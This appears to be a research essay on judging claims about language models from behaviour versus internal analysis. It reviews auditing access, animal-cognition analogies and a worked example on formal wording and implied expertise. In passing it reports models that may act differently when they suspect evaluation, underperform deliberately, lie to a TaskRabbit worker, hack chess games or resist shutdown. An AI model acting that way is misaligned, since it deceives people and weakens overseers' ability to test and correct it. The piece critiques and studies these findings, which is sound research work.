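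They also draw on research into electric fish, which locate objects by producing an electric field. Scientists first studied the fish's brains using signals that covered the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they learned that prey produces much more localised signals, and with similar signals they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Similarly, a researcher who does not know when a model shows a behaviour may examine its internals on the wrong inputs, as probably happened with the fixed prompts in AuditBench.

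Friedman and Duede's argument is strong against a probe tested in one narrow setting, but an investigator could run the same probe in all the situations they recommend. The investigator could change the evidence about the client, record both the model's answer and the probe's reading, and see whether the two change together.

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) defends behavioural experiments on practical grounds. Researchers used prompts to discover that models can learn from examples in their input and that asking them to reason step by step improves their answers. Prompts can also suggest why a model has an ability. Early GPT-4 was much better at a simple cipher that shifted letters by 1, 3 or 13 places, the most common shifts on the internet, than at the same cipher with other shifts. The difference points to the influence of training data, and finding it did not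 require looking inside the model. Holtzman and Tan regard internal analysis as complementary, and suggest that researchers should often use prompts to identify a behaviour and then internal analysis to explain it.

However, they also write that language models "do not suffer from observer effects", meaning that being observed does not change their behaviour. This assumption is no longer safe, because in most runs of some tests Claude Mythos 5.2 considers whether it is being evaluated. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, more prompts of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

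Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) take the opposing position in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that auditors need white-box access for stronger attacks and more informative tests, as well as "outside-the-box" access to information such as how the developer trained the model. A black-box search for harmful behaviour gives only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, because a prompt that nobody tried might produce something worse. Black-box access was not enough in the game with deliberately underperforming models, which supports their view.

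A white-box attack that uses steering to make a closed model misbehave may overstate the danger from customers who can only send the model text, but it matters a great deal if someone steals the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit because the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee covers only the inputs the auditor tried, and it fails if the model recognises the audit and behaves differently.

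The roles of behavioural and internal evidence therefore depend on the claim. An auditor who wants to know whether customers can obtain dangerous instructions should begin with prompts, then use internal attacks to look for weaknesses the prompts missed. For a claim about what a model represents, behavioural tests can supply rival explanations and inputs that distinguish them, but deciding between them requires examining or changing the model's internals.

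AuditBench also offers a practical reason to give auditors more access, even if they never read a model's internal activity. Its most successful tools work only if the auditor can write part of the model's reply, have the model write the user's messages or bypass the chat format. Without these options, an auditor would have been limited to ordinary chat, which found the planted behaviour in only about a third of runs.

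## What should a claim about concepts from behaviour alone have to show?

Many researchers can study the leading commercial models only through ordinary chat. Psychologists face a similar limit with animals and infants, whom they cannot ask what they are thinking. One of their best-known failures shows why claims based on behaviour need standards.

### Lessons from the ape-language studies

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs within a few years. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words to express something new. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) recounts how the excitement over such results ended. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to converse with his own chimpanzee, Nim, documented every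 interaction between Nim and the trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they wanted to see. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a jumbled, repeated request for an orange, so Nim might have learned only that signing a lot brings food.

Earlier researchers had collected impressive examples without counting the unimpressive ones. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, she could have been inventing a name for it, or she could have been signing "water" for the lake and "bird" for the swan. Deciding between these would have required knowing how often she put unrelated signs together.

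Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute see similar faults in research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people do not want it to have. GPT-4 is widely reported to have hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to the worker to get past a test that keeps out bots, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of hacking included unexpected moves, which could just be bad moves. In a study of deliberate underperformance, the prompt included an instruction to give wrong answers, so the models may just have followed it.

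The paper also proposes a control for experiments with conflicting instructions. A researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts much as it wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, its behaviour in the shutdown test may have little to do with survival.

Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers include control conditions, define in advance what would count as evidence, and report how often a behaviour occurs as well as striking examples. They also advise against mentalistic language that the experiment cannot support. For instance, saying that a model deceived someone implies that it held accurate information while giving false information. This is a claim about the model's representations, even if the study recorded only false statements.

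Some researchers accepted the need for controls but defended using single examples to refute universal claims. If a developer says a model always follows its rules, one clear violation disproves this. A single example is much weaker evidence of a tendency. Summerfield and colleagues compare such an example to a tennis player wrongly calling a serve out, which could be cheating or a mistake.

Summerfield and colleagues argue against mentalistic language by pointing out that an actor who plays a gangster need not be violent in real life. The researchers who defended single examples replied that this comparison supports such language, because users deal with a character that the model plays, and we can often describe that character in terms of beliefs and desires. The language seems reasonable as a latent-variable claim about the character, provided that it predicts behaviour in many different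 scenarios, but it does not explain how the model produces the character.

Another objection is that waiting for strong evidence is too risky if scheming could be catastrophic. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) agree that weak evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation, but insist that researchers should still describe it as weak. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) takes a similar position, accepting several of the criticisms while judging that the behaviours found so far are a genuine concern.

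Behaviour can still provide evidence about a model's concepts. Some critics accept a behavioural test as evidence of an ability only if there is a theoretical reason to expect it, such as the right kind of architecture. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, argues that this rule would absurdly make failing the test evidence that the model has the right architecture.

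Suppose half of all models have the required architecture, 60 per cent of those have the ability, and no other models do. A randomly chosen model then has a 30 per cent chance of having the ability, and under the rule, passing the test must not change that chance. If passing raises the chance to 90 per cent for models with the required architecture, the overall chance can stay at 30 per cent only if passing also lowers the probability that a model has that architecture from one half to one third. Failing must then raise that probability above one half.

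### Stating the claim and its limits

A researcher should first say whether the claim is about sensitivity, a latent variable or a representation. Otherwise, readers may take evidence for a modest claim as evidence for a stronger one. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims about the insides of models from 50 papers. They judged that roughly half were worded in a way that could imply more than the methods had established, often through verbs such as "encodes" or "represents". That share is uncertain, since seven language models that classified the same claims gave rates from 34 to 66 per cent.

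Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers also specify three things, using terms that apply to prompts as well as to internal activity. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of changes the researcher may make. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. For the chatbot that refuses to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", a researcher could write:

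- **Estimand:** the average fall in the refusal rate when "stop" replaces "kill" in 300 routine programming questions.
- **Edits allowed:** replacing that verb and nothing else.
- **Explanations left over:** the model judges the original requests harmful, or it has learned to refuse requests containing "kill" without judging them.

Fixing the estimand prevents the researcher from trying many measures and reporting the one with the largest effect. Listing the edits makes it harder to generalise to edits that nobody tried, and listing the remaining explanations makes it harder to present one of them as the finding. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. Telling them apart takes a magnet. Someone without one can still describe the filings accurately but should not say which is magnetised.

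### Rival explanations and control edits

Before running the experiment, a researcher should write down the rival explanations and what each predicts. Otherwise, almost any result can seem to support the favoured explanation. In the shutdown experiments, for example, the hypothesis of a strong survival drive predicted resistance even under clear instructions, so full compliance counted against that hypothesis.

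Researchers can easily miss a rival explanation, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell shows in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a summary of a 2025 lecture. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a wooden puppet struggle to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others.

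In 2012, another group pointed out that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When the group made the climber bounce only after being pushed down, the infants seemed to prefer the character associated with the bouncing. The original lead author replied that the new scenes had made the climber's goal harder to recognise. In 2024, a replication of the original study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. The original study had included several controls, but none for bouncing. Someone who doubted the researchers' explanation might have noticed this before the experiment began.

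Using several edits with different side effects makes it less likely that a side effect explains the result. Mitchell describes the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed both when the questioner did not know the answer and when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Both changes deprived Hans of useful facial cues but had little else in common. Pfungst concluded that Hans was reading the questioner's expression to know when to stop.

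Control edits are still necessary, because all the test edits may share a side effect. In the dispute over image classifiers, for instance, every texture could also carry colours and pieces of outline. Controls also matter in research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful examples makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Gupta and colleagues trained a Llama model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences instead, and about 6 per cent of its coherent responses still counted as misaligned. Finding the same rate after harmful training would therefore not show that the harmful content caused it.

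### Testing for a missing concept

A researcher who thinks a model lacks a concept should try to help it succeed at the task, because making the task harder and recording more failures does not show which requirement the model cannot meet.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe a similar mistake about dogs. Researchers hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dogs that the container was empty. The dogs often failed to find the reward, so the researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container had distracted the dogs, and several independent tests now suggest that dogs have this ability.

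With a language model, the researcher could simplify the answer format, let the model reason before answering, or state an inference that it may have missed, as SCALPEL did by saying that Anna recognised what was in the container. Each change needs a control of similar length and prominence that leaves out the helpful information. If a change helps more than its control, a missing concept probably didn't cause the original failure, unless the change gave away the answer. If none helps, the concept is more likely to be missing, although the researcher may not have found the right kind of help.

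People should also attempt the same items, so that models are not held to standards that people would not meet either. Van Duijn and colleagues warn against this kind of anthropocentric bias.

A score far below chance does not prove that a model is hiding knowledge. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how neuropsychologists use such scores to detect patients who deliberately do badly on a memory test. If each question has two possible answers, a patient is unlikely to score far below 50 per cent without knowing the correct ones. A model with such a score is also unlikely to be guessing, but it may be following a misleading cue, as GPT-4 did with the label on the transparent container.

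### New inputs and repeated runs

An explanation based on one set of prompts may depend on accidents of those prompts, so the researcher should use it to predict results on new ones. Mitchell's group found that even correct answers can come from the wrong rule. They gave models puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. When the models produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. The models received the colours as numbers, and in one puzzle Gemini based its rule on properties of those numbers. A researcher could look for such rules by assigning different numbers to the colours.

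A latent-variable claim needs two further checks, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* borrows from research on measurement. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same quantity agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure distinguishes that quantity from others. If a researcher claims to measure how expert a model takes its user to be, estimates based on different kinds of answers should be similar, and they should not change just because the user is polite.

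Repeated sampling keeps a researcher from mistaking random variation for an effect, but the scoring can vary too. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same responses with different judge models and cut-offs, the apparent rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. A researcher who changed the judge halfway through a study could therefore find a more than threefold difference in an unchanged model.

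Researchers should record the exact model version, the dates, the system prompt, the temperature, any tools available and whether the model could reason before answering. Other researchers will need these records if they get a different result. A company may update a model without changing its name, but repeating a fixed set of prompts at the beginning and end of the study can reveal the change.

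### A trial run on an open model

Before applying a method to a closed model, a researcher can try it on an open one and check the conclusion against the model's internal activity. The researcher should write down the conclusion from behaviour before anyone looks at that activity, because a vague conclusion is easy to reinterpret to fit the results. If the method often points to the wrong mechanism in open models, there is little reason to trust it on closed ones.

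A method's success on an open model is weaker evidence that it works on a closed model, because the same behaviour can come from different internal processes. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B, both open models, encode numbers quite differently. Testing the method on several models from different developers would better show how often it works.

### An invented example: formal wording and expertise

In this invented example, a researcher notices that a closed chatbot gives more technical answers to formally worded questions and suspects that the model treats formal wording as a sign of expertise.

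The researcher collects 200 everyday questions about medicines and measures how often the answer contains a technical term, such as "anticoagulant", without explaining it. The estimand is the average difference in this rate between formal questions and informal controls. The edits may change a question's style but may not add technical terms. A judge model scores each answer without seeing the question, and two people check a sample of 300 scores.

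The researcher writes down three explanations and their predictions:

| Explanation | Longer or politer informal wording | Formal wording when the prompt states the user's background |
|---|---|---|
| The model infers expertise from formal wording | No effect | Much smaller effect than usual |
| The model copies the user's style | No effect | Usual effect |
| The model responds to length or politeness | Some effect | Usual effect |

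The first experiment uses three formal versions with different side effects and two informal controls. The researcher collects ten answers to each version of each question, in random order and at the default settings:

| Version | Example | Answers with an unexplained term |
|---|---|---|
| Formal vocabulary | "I'm using blood thinners, am I permitted to consume ibuprofen?" | 56% |
| Formal grammar | "I am on blood thinners. May I take ibuprofen?" | 58% |
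| Indirect request | "I am on blood thinners and should like to know whether I may take ibuprofen." | 60% |
| Longer control | "I'm on blood thinners, so yeah, just wondering, can I take ibuprofen or what?" | 41% |
| Polite control | "Hi! I'm on blood thinners, can I take ibuprofen please? Thanks!" | 43% |

The formal versions average 58 per cent and the controls 42 per cent, so the effect is 16 percentage points. If the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 36 points, the standard error is 36/√200, or about 2.5 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is 11 to 21 points. The calculation uses the 200 questions as the sample size because the ten answers to each question are not independent. The original informal wording scores 40 per cent, only 2 points below the controls, so length and politeness have little effect by themselves.

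The second experiment compares the other two explanations. The researcher adds "I'm a second-year nursing student" to formal and informal questions. As a control, the researcher adds "I'm in my twenties and live in Leeds" instead:

| Sentence added | Informal question | Formal question | Effect of formal wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Leeds | 41% | 56% | 15 points |
| Nursing student | 57% | 61% | 4 points |

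When the prompt states the user's background, the effect of formal wording falls by 11 points, with an interval of about 4 to 18. A model that only copied the user's style should have shown the usual effect in both rows. The rates are far from 100 per cent, so the effect had room to be larger. The remaining effect is four points, with an interval of −1 to 9, so some copying may still occur. The nursing sentence is also evidence of the user's general education, so the experiment cannot show whether the model infers medical expertise or just education.

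The third experiment tests a latent-variable claim on 200 new questions. In the second experiment, the nursing sentence and formal wording raised the rate of unexplained terms by about the same amount. If a single estimate of expertise lies behind the model's answers, they should also have similar effects on other signs that the model takes the user for an expert. The researcher writes down this prediction and then measures two more outputs. All the changes below are relative to an informal question with the Leeds sentence:

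| Output | Effect of nursing sentence | Effect of formal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a technical term unexplained | +16 points | +15 points |
| Does not advise asking a professional | +11 points | +9 points |
| Gives a specific dose or limit | +13 points | +2 points |

The prediction holds for advice to ask a professional but fails for doses, where the two effects differ by 11 points, with an interval of 6 to 16. This cannot be just because the model requires stronger signs of expertise before giving a dose, since the nursing sentence was no stronger a sign by the other two measures. The model may treat a stated background as a reason to give doses in a way that it does not treat formal wording.

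The researcher tried the method on an open model before the closed one, and found that formal wording raised the rate of unexplained terms by 14 points. A direction in the open model's internal activity separated users with stated medical training from users with other stated jobs. Removing this direction reduced the effect of formal wording to 6 points, while removing random directions of the same size left it at 13 or 14. The direction therefore seems to carry part of the effect in the open model, although it may also carry information about education.

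The researcher's original sentence goes further than these results. The strongest sentences they support are:

| Kind of claim | Strongest supported sentence |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | "In this version of the chatbot, at default settings, formal wording raised the rate of unexplained technical terms by about 16 percentage points across 200 questions about medicines." |
| Latent variable | "On new questions about medicines, formal wording and a stated nursing background had similar effects on explanations and referrals but not on doses, so one estimate of the user's expertise does not account for all three." |
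| Representation | "An open model has an internal direction related to medical training that contributes to a similar effect, but whether the closed chatbot has one is unknown." |
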